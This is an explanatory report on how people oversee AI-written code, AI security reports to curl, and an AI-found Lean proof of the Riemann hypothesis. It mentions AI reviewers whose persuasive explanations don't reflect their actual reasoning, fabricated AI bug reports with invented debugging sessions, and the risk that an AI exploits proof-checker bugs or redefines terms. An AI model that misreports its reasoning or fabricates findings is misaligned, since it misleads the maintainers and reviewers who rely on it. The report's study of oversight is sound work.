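A code reviewer most needs help with changes that look right and pass their tests but are wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Stronger tests, followed by a check of every label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models then reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests.

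Every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. Haiku, the smallest, accepted 78% at low effort and 51% at high. The models rejected correct patches much less often. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at every setting, and no model rejected more than 7 at any setting.

A team that relied on the AI reviewer alone would benefit modestly. Suppose 1,000 patches arrive and 167 are wrong, the rate that Shen and colleagues found among Django patches that had passed the original tests. Opus at high effort would accept about 76 of the wrong patches and reject about 48 of the correct ones. Correct patches would make up 91% of those accepted, up from 83% of those that arrived. The review costs only about 12 cents per patch, so it may well be worth having as an extra check.

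The reviewers may be better than these figures suggest, because the stronger tests were based on the official fix for each problem and sometimes checked for behaviour that the original bug report did not require. An AI coder judged that the report did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly required it for only 6. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those 6. Without the 32 patches, the evidence that more effort helps is no longer conclusive for any of the models. Human reviewers could face the same problem, since whether work is faulty depends on what was requested.

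Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their written comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. A person who read the comments as well as the verdict could have caught some of these patches. But Shen and colleagues did not examine the comments on accepted correct patches in the same way, so it is unclear how many harmless remarks that person would also have to read. They also didn't ask people to review the patches, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an unassisted developer would have done better.

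Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake and find fault with correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more detailed instructions can make a model more likely to criticise correct code, and that the model sometimes gives a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its verdict.

Knowing the official fix did not seem to help Opus judge patches. It could often reproduce the fix from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of wrong patches when it recalled the whole fix and 27% when it recalled part of it. It may have been comparing the patch with the remembered fix instead of working out what the code did. Another possible explanation is that problems with well-known fixes are harder to review.

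### Whether writer and reviewer share mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. The same applies when one AI writes code and another reviews it. If neither has learned a particular rule, the writer may break it and the reviewer will approve the result.

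Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in three small experiments with bugs planted in short functions. The reviewers saw the code but no specification of what it should do. In the first experiment, Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year mistake, on every attempt. The second used five bugs that break the conventions of a particular field, and Claude's success depended on whether the code contained a clue. It always noticed a flat tax rate used instead of tax bands, but it never noticed a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two dates, and questioned whether the data were in order instead.

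The third experiment used four reviewing models from three model families. None of them detected that a function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can serve as the main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this error in all five attempts, while Claude missed it in all five and described the swapped figures as correct. A Claude model asked to write that function might well have made the same mistake. Using a reviewer from another company helped with the fuel reserves but not with the medical rule.

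Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which state the required result for particular inputs and fail automatically if the code gives a different one. These caught every bug, but he wrote them knowing where the bugs were, which gave them an unfair advantage. The bugs were also planted, so the experiments are stronger evidence that reviewers share gaps in knowledge than that AI writers make these mistakes in practice.

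In a larger experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The errors found overlapped by 41% between the two models and by 52% between separate reviews by Claude, so using a different model made the reviews somewhat less alike but far from independent.

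Having the same model review the work in a fresh session may be an easier way to get some independence. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 open-source models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. In Song's own data, though, review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

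Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. Song cites a 2025 study in which Elliot Kim and colleagues analysed more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike. A team that replaces both its writer and its reviewer with better models may therefore get fewer faults, but a larger share of the remaining ones could be faults that both models miss.

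A human specialist without AI can be valuable here, even if slower and less thorough than the models. Someone who codes hospital diagnoses for a living would probably know the rule that all four models missed. A programmer who didn't know diagnosis coding would probably miss it too, and four approving AI reviews would give them no reason to look it up.

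## Records of code review in companies and open-source projects

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of their oversight. For every pull request, a site such as GitHub stores who reviewed it, their comments on specific lines, how long they took and whether anyone later undid the change. Researchers can use these records to follow the same developers for years, through several generations of AI tools. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and the records don't show how much of a change the reviewer read before approving it.

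### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. He measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit the use of AI coding tools. He and colleagues analysed its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

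The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company therefore reached its target in the tenth month, but the announcement made little difference. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more.

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer submits 30% more pull requests and those colleagues submit 10% more, the 10% probably has some other cause. The researchers would therefore attribute an increase of only about 20% to AI.

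The main estimate is that by April 2026 AI had multiplied developers' output by about 1.5, and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the doubling. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, the estimated effect ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the two lowest estimates are not statistically significant. The comparison group also included some AI use. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the tools' logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

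The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, though some of the extra lines may be padding. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

By April 2026 the company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, and AI reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before the mandate and 21% at the end. Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the mandate.

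These percentages hide how much work the reviewers were doing. Because the total grew so much, the shares translate roughly as follows, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. But the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

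Human review also got slower. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the decision than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and less time afterward. Among pull requests with human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the peak and at least 73 hours in 2026, still above the 63 hours before volume rose. Average waits fell mainly because more changes received no human comments.

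Even so, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. However, with AI use at its April 2026 level, developers submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The researchers checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes more often. In the week after merging an AI-written change, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than after merging other changes. Authors were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general. Results after two weeks were similar. This check misses any fault that a colleague repaired or that took longer to appear.

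### From code written to software released

Developers can open more pull requests without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption may have been using it privately.

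They measured output at six stages. Lines of code make up files, and developers save sets of changes to those files as commits. Commits go into pull requests, pull requests into projects, and projects eventually publish releases. The table gives the percentage increase at each stage 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, from the version of 27 May 2026:

| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
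|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228 | 51 | 36 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741 | 187 | 109 | 65 | 26 | 20 |
| Agents that work on their own | 658 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 14 | – |
| All three added together | 1,630 | 290 | 180 | 150 | 50 | 30 |

Published summaries of the paper differ because they use different rows. MIT Sloan reports the combined figures, in which coding activity rose by up to 180% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports the figures for agents that work alongside the developer, which are 741% more code and 20% more releases. The combined figures add effects from different groups of developers, so no single group was observed to gain 180%.

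As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two non-AI tools. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, made 23% more commits in the long run. Those who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase. The AI effects are therefore unlikely to be only a burst of activity when people try something new.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a weak-link model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as testing, design and review. If AI speeds up one stage and people do no more work at the next, part of the gain is lost. Let A be the factor by which output rises at one stage, and G the factor by which it then rises at the next:

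G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. Plentiful code can largely make up for a shortage of review if σ is above 1, but people have to keep pace with the code if it is below 1. The researchers estimated θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which gives ρ = −3.

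Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts that the number of files will rise by a factor of [0.75 × 3.28^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3), or 1.54. Repeating the calculation gives increases of 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These predictions are fairly close to the observed figures, except for pull requests. But the researchers chose θ and σ to fit these same observations, so the match is only weak evidence that the model is right.

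If the model is right, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% unless the later stages also sped up. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, which suggests they help with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of these stages.

Review is one of the human steps in this account, but the study did not measure reviewers' time or separate review from other work. Releases could lag for reasons unrelated to reviewers. For example, a team that publishes once a month may put more changes into each release. Fewer releases may also be a sign that oversight is working, if reviewers are rejecting bad changes. The study has no direct measure of software quality that could separate these explanations.

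### Faster decisions with AI reviewers

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of review itself, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divides each project's history into three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in reviews. In the second, language models commented on changes. In the third, AI agents that could look up the rest of the code and run tools also took part.

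The projects adopted AI in three ways. Of the projects, 46% gradually used it for more reviews, 22% used language models heavily from the start, and 32% made little use of AI until agents arrived and then adopted them quickly. Among the gradual adopters, review time fell from 8.5 days per thousand changed lines before AI to 6.0 with agents. Among the projects that adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. Review time did not change significantly in the projects that had used language models heavily from the start.

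Measuring time per thousand lines makes these gains hard to interpret. If a 100-line change waits one day for a decision, that is ten days per thousand lines. If AI writes the same change in 200 lines and it still waits one day, the figure falls to five, although the review was no faster. In the two groups that sped up, agents also tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But the statistical models included the size of the change, and the pattern of human and AI participation was still the strongest factor in review speed.

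Reviews did not improve by the study's measures, which count "review smells" (signs of a poor process). These include waiting more than two days for a decision, changing more than 500 lines at once and leaving out the context. With language models or agents involved, 78% to 94% of pull requests had at least one smell, compared with 69% to 76% when only humans reviewed them.

Most of that difference came from a single smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Among humans, this can mean that two colleagues approve each other's work without checking it carefully. But a project that has one AI review every pull request will always have this smell, however good the AI is. Relying on one AI reviewer is a real risk because it may keep missing the same faults, but the measure doesn't show whether it did. The smell for missing reviews has the opposite flaw,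 because a change no longer counts as unreviewed once an AI takes part, even if no human looks at it.

The order of comments shows more clearly how human work changed. In many of the faster reviews, an agent posted a summary of the change and a human then replied with one short comment. One human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. That reviewer may have read the code carefully or judged only the agent's summary.

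### Human comments in AI research projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who propose testing whether developers understand their own work, looked for signs of declining human attention in open-source AI projects. Their data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

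Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, almost the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with detected AI use, the typical rate was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific AI users probably caused it.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in one quarter. The researchers call these accounts "fleet operators" because they use automation to submit work in bulk. Humans reviewed about half of the accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point of the later period. Among projects active throughout, the typical later rate was 40%, so part of the fall came from a changing mix of projects. Some of the pull requests may also be routine updates that need little review,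 because the researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone.

The clearest change was a drop in the number of human comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use, and to 36% for those with it. The figures cover only pull requests that a human had reviewed, so the drop isn't due to more changes skipping review.

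But the median regular contributor also submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If the lines under review grew at the same rate and comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, the total number of comments would have risen by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures describe different groups, but it agrees with what happened at the company that doubled its output. Reviewers seem to be writing at least as many comments as before, while the amount of code has grown much faster.

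Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say, or correct the spelling without understanding what the code does. People may also comment less because AI reviewers have already pointed out the small faults. If AI uses more lines to write the same function, comments per line will fall even when reviewers examine each function as closely as before.

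The division into AI and non-AI work is also unreliable. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but they treat this as a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Some of the changes counted as human-written were probably AI-written, which may explain why comments fell in both groups.

### Conflicting counts of unreviewed changes

Other studies differ on how often people review changes written by AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded human participation in 84% of agents' pull requests to popular projects. According to the paper, maintainers may read a change without commenting, so the true share with no oversight is probably lower.

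Practice has also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, among merged pull requests, more than half of those written by agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. This is the best evidence that teams adapted, because it suggests they trusted agents too much at first and then started checking them.

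In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had launched the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author makes more sense for judging oversight, since the developer answers for the work and is not a separate check on it.

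Findings also conflict on how much discussion AI-written changes attract. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests than of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments than human-written ones, even though projects merged them faster on average. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. The samples cover different agents and projects, so no single figure describes how people review AI-written code.

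### Figures from companies that sell AI reviewers

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish much larger counts from their products' usage data. In *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, GitHub reports that its Copilot reviewer has completed more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five code reviews on the site. Atlassian says its AI reviewer shortened pull request times by 30.8%.

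The counts are good evidence that AI review is now common, but weak evidence that it works well, because the sellers choose which results to publish and outsiders usually can't check the data. Shorter wait times can mean either more efficient oversight or less oversight. At the company that He and colleagues studied, wait times fell when more changes skipped careful human review.

In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub explains that it tests its AI reviewer on known faults and also tracks how it performs on real pull requests. On real pull requests, it counts developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the AI's comments and checks whether they resolve the issues it raised before merging. These measures can show whether developers find the comments useful, but not what the AI missed, because developers can't react to a comment it didn't make.

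*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), an independent study, tested an industry claim that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments once AI review is switched on. It examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those that only an AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only humans had reviewed. Authors or maintainers also abandoned more of the AI-only group. Maintainers may have ignored unpromising changes, leaving them with only an automatic AI review, so these differences don't prove that the AI reviews were worse.

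### Whether oversight thinned or adapted

These records could mean that human oversight is declining. At the company with the mandate, people now comment on about a fifth of changes and don't review a third of them at all. In AI research projects, comments per line have fallen by more than half. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of three software projects, in which parts of the code with less participation in review had more defects after release. If this pattern still holds, less human review should eventually lead to more defects.

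These figures could also mean that reviewers adapted. AI now examines most changes at that company, people still write as many comments as before, and reversals have not increased. Reviewers may be focusing on the changes that need the most attention, which would be sensible now that the number of changes has tripled.

There is fairly strong evidence that human attention per change has fallen in both companies and open-source projects. The evidence that quality held is much weaker. It comes mainly from reverts and quick fixes at one company, which reflect faults noticed soon after the merge. This evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it would miss an undiscovered security hole or code that becomes harder to change each year.

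Two studies found some signs of that slower kind of harm. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' work cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' code contained more duplication than human-written code, but reviewers felt better about approving it. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that adopting the AI code editor Cursor sped up open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term. Neither problem would usually lead a team to reverse a change the following week.

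It is also unclear how well AI reviewers replace the human reviews that no longer happen. The AI reviewers in the Django experiment accepted many of the wrong patches, but a hurried person who approves without comment may do no better.

The records provide even less evidence about unassisted reviewers, because they don't show who reviewed without AI. A comment from a person's account counts as human even if an AI drafted it, and most developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues had used AI for review. The records are good evidence that there is more code than reviewers can keep up with, but they can't show whether the code is too difficult for unassisted people to review.

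A company could learn much more by giving experienced developers a random sample of the changes that only an AI had reviewed, and enough time to examine them properly. If the developers found few serious faults, the company could be more confident that its review process had adapted. To learn what people can do without help, it would also have to make some of the developers review the changes without AI.

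## Two cases, curl's security reports and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Code review records show which changes people approved, but rarely what reviewers had to work out about each change. Daniel Stenberg has described in detail what reviewers have to work out about security reports. He founded curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) puts the number of installed copies at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and printers.

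Anyone who thinks they have found a vulnerability in curl, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, can report it to the project's small security team. The team decides whether the flaw is real and how dangerous it is to users. In this case, the outsiders who send the reports are the AI-assisted actors, and the maintainers who judge the reports are the overseers.

### From fabricated reports to sound ones

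curl used to pay a bounty for reports of real vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, says the money was there to get people to spend time and energy looking for flaws. Chatbots then made it possible to write a report with very little of either, and in 2025 fabricated reports overwhelmed the team. The talk takes one of them apart. It blamed a function that does not exist and described a crash that does not happen, with an invented debugging session as evidence.

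The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. According to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), Stenberg said by April that the fabricated reports had stopped and curl was getting more and more good ones, almost all made with AI. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send nonsense, but AI models were also getting better at finding real bugs, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

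Stenberg dates the new phase to around March. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Halfway through the release cycle, it had already confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities for the next release. In his weekly email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

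The maintainers then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They rested, and some caught up on reviewing changes that other people had been waiting for. They reopened reporting in August, and the flood of reports continued into the autumn.

### Why a sound report takes longer to judge

A fabricated report tends to fail an early check. If it describes a bug in a function that isn't in the code, a maintainer can find that out with a quick search and close the report. Doing this many times a day still wore the curl team down.

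When a sound report passes the early checks, the maintainer has more to do. According to *The pressure*, he verifies the claim, judges how serious it is, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code and then writes a public advisory. He discusses all of this with the reporter and the rest of the team. Stenberg says that a report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick.

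Suppose the team receives thirty reports in a month. If all of them are fabricated and each takes fifteen minutes to reject, the team spends seven and a half hours on them. If all of them describe real faults and each takes four hours, the team spends 120 hours, or three working weeks for one person. The better reports take sixteen times as much work, even though there are no more of them.

Much of the assessment is deciding whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. AI-assisted reports now often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Running it is a bounded check that settles whether the fault exists. Whether the fault puts anyone at risk is an unbounded question that depends on whether an attacker could create the same conditions, whether the documentation already warns against using curl that way, and whether any real application does so. AI models often find strange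 combinations of options that no user is likely to try. They are also poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg adds that human reporters are too.

The reports are also long, often hundreds of lines, and explain the same thing several times. Some are duplicates, because different people run the same tools on the same code.

curl's maintainers are not unassisted overseers. They use AI tools to analyse their code and to review changes. But if AI is weak at judging whether a bug matters for security, it can't relieve them of the part of the job that has grown most.

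### Forty-five findings from one scan

In late October 2026 curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) tells what happened next. On 5 November the team received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. (It listed 23 ordinary bugs separately.) Over the following days the maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45:

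| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| A real bug but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the matter backwards. Its suggested fix would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the scanner's reports, 91% identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. If the maintainers had trusted the scanner completely, they would have issued 45 security warnings, 40 of them unnecessary, and everyone who distributes curl would have had to act on them. Ignoring the scanner would have left 41 real faults in the program.

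If each finding took two hours to judge, the maintainers spent 90 hours, or 18 for every vulnerability they confirmed. They then had 41 problems to fix. The scanner had suggested patches for several, but most of those fixes still took human effort, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote.

The 11% is lower than curl's average for 2026, and the 80% is far above the roughly 43% of reports that were ordinary bugs earlier in the year. Part of the difference arises because the maintainers had recently made their criteria for a low-severity vulnerability stricter. Some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. In June, Stenberg projected that curl would publish about 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, which at one report a day suggests a rough earlier rate of one in six.

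Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if its findings stay this trivial. But in September an Anthropic employee used the same scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours, gave it curl's first "high" rating since 2023 and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The reporter had supplied a complete working demonstration, which is probably why the team could confirm such a complicated flaw so quickly. The maintainers still had to judge how likely an attack was, and chose "high" over "critical" because an attack would require so many conditions to be met.

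Some of curl's users have urged the team to ignore anything made with AI. Stenberg answers that this would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed. All of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent, so ignoring AI-assisted reports would have meant ignoring all of them. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems publicly, so that others can help assess them. Reporting problems publicly doesn't reduce the work each report needs, and it gives attackers a little longer to use a flaw before users receive the fix.

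### Scarce triage

Security teams call this sorting of reports triage. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues that triage has replaced discovery as the bottleneck. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) explains that maintainers traditionally owed security researchers a prompt answer because researchers offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers can get much the same findings by running an AI model themselves, and so can attackers. A report from a stranger now adds little, since the maintainer still has to find out whether it is real. Valsorda at first thought curl's July pause went too far, but found he had no argument that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

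Valsorda's argument fits most of the 45 findings well, but it fits the September flaw less well because the reporter had already done much of the triage by proving that the attack worked. He also thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck. They may, but an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while the maintainers have to go through the whole list.

Stenberg's talk quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and curl's experience suggests it is too short for findings that turn out to be real.

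Other projects report a similar strain. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are low-quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors, which also reported the fastest growth in submissions. Maintainers of those projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality. The estimate combines low-quality and AI-generated work, though, and curl's experience since March shows that AI-written reports can be mostly accurate and still overwhelm a team.

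Three in four maintainers in the survey use AI to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. About a quarter of projects have no check for AI-assisted code. Respondents thought AI cut their review time by more than 40%, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates are unreliable.

One response is for whoever runs the scan to also triage the findings. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. If there had been 3,000 raw findings and each had taken half an hour to read, the projects would have faced 1,500 hours of reading. Handling the 99 checked reports at four hours each would take about 400 hours.

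Somebody still had to sort the findings, but two large companies can do this more easily than six groups of maintainers. The total of 99 doesn't show how many of the findings the companies threw out were real vulnerabilities.

### How a computer checks a proof

In November 2026, mathematicians received a single piece of AI-assisted work far too long for anyone to read, and within a day they settled whether it was correct.

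The work was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of ½.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and did not write an ordinary paper to go with it. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Alpöge explained that prose versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

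A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary mathematical proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, and each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. To prove that the square of an even number is even, for instance, the author writes the number as 2k and shows that (2k)² equals 2 × 2k², which is twice a whole number. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any is missing or invalid.

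Writing proofs in this form used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about twenty years of human work and half a million lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in eleven days.

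### What people still had to check

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained the problem on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One of his examples is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A reader has to know that convention to see the error.

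Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any AI-written formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, answers all four for Alpöge's proof and certifies that it is correct.

*Does the formal statement match the informal one?* It did, and this was the easiest part because specialists in Lean and number theory had already carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The part of Alpöge's code that states what he proved is also very short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, points out that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it.

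*Does the code compile?* The code compiles if all of it runs through Lean without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output. Compiling a proof this way takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

*Does the code prove that statement?* An author could redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines so that a familiar sentence meant something much easier to prove. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A proof could also assume its conclusion, so checkers listed every assumption behind the result and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

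It was reasonable to worry that the proof exploited a fault in Lean, because AI models had helped people find several such faults earlier in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains the usual protection, which is to run a proof through several checkers by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just created a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. This checker accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

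By the evening of the first day, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files had compiled and that independent checkers had accepted the full proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so he used one of the producer's own tools to check its work. That would be a serious weakness in a code review, but it matters much less here because the checking programs gave the verdict and other people could repeat every run.

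### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

After the certification, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but almost none could explain why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. The first had a readable proof. The second had a paper with a clear strategy, but the paper needed more work. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but noted that there was at least a human author to ask.

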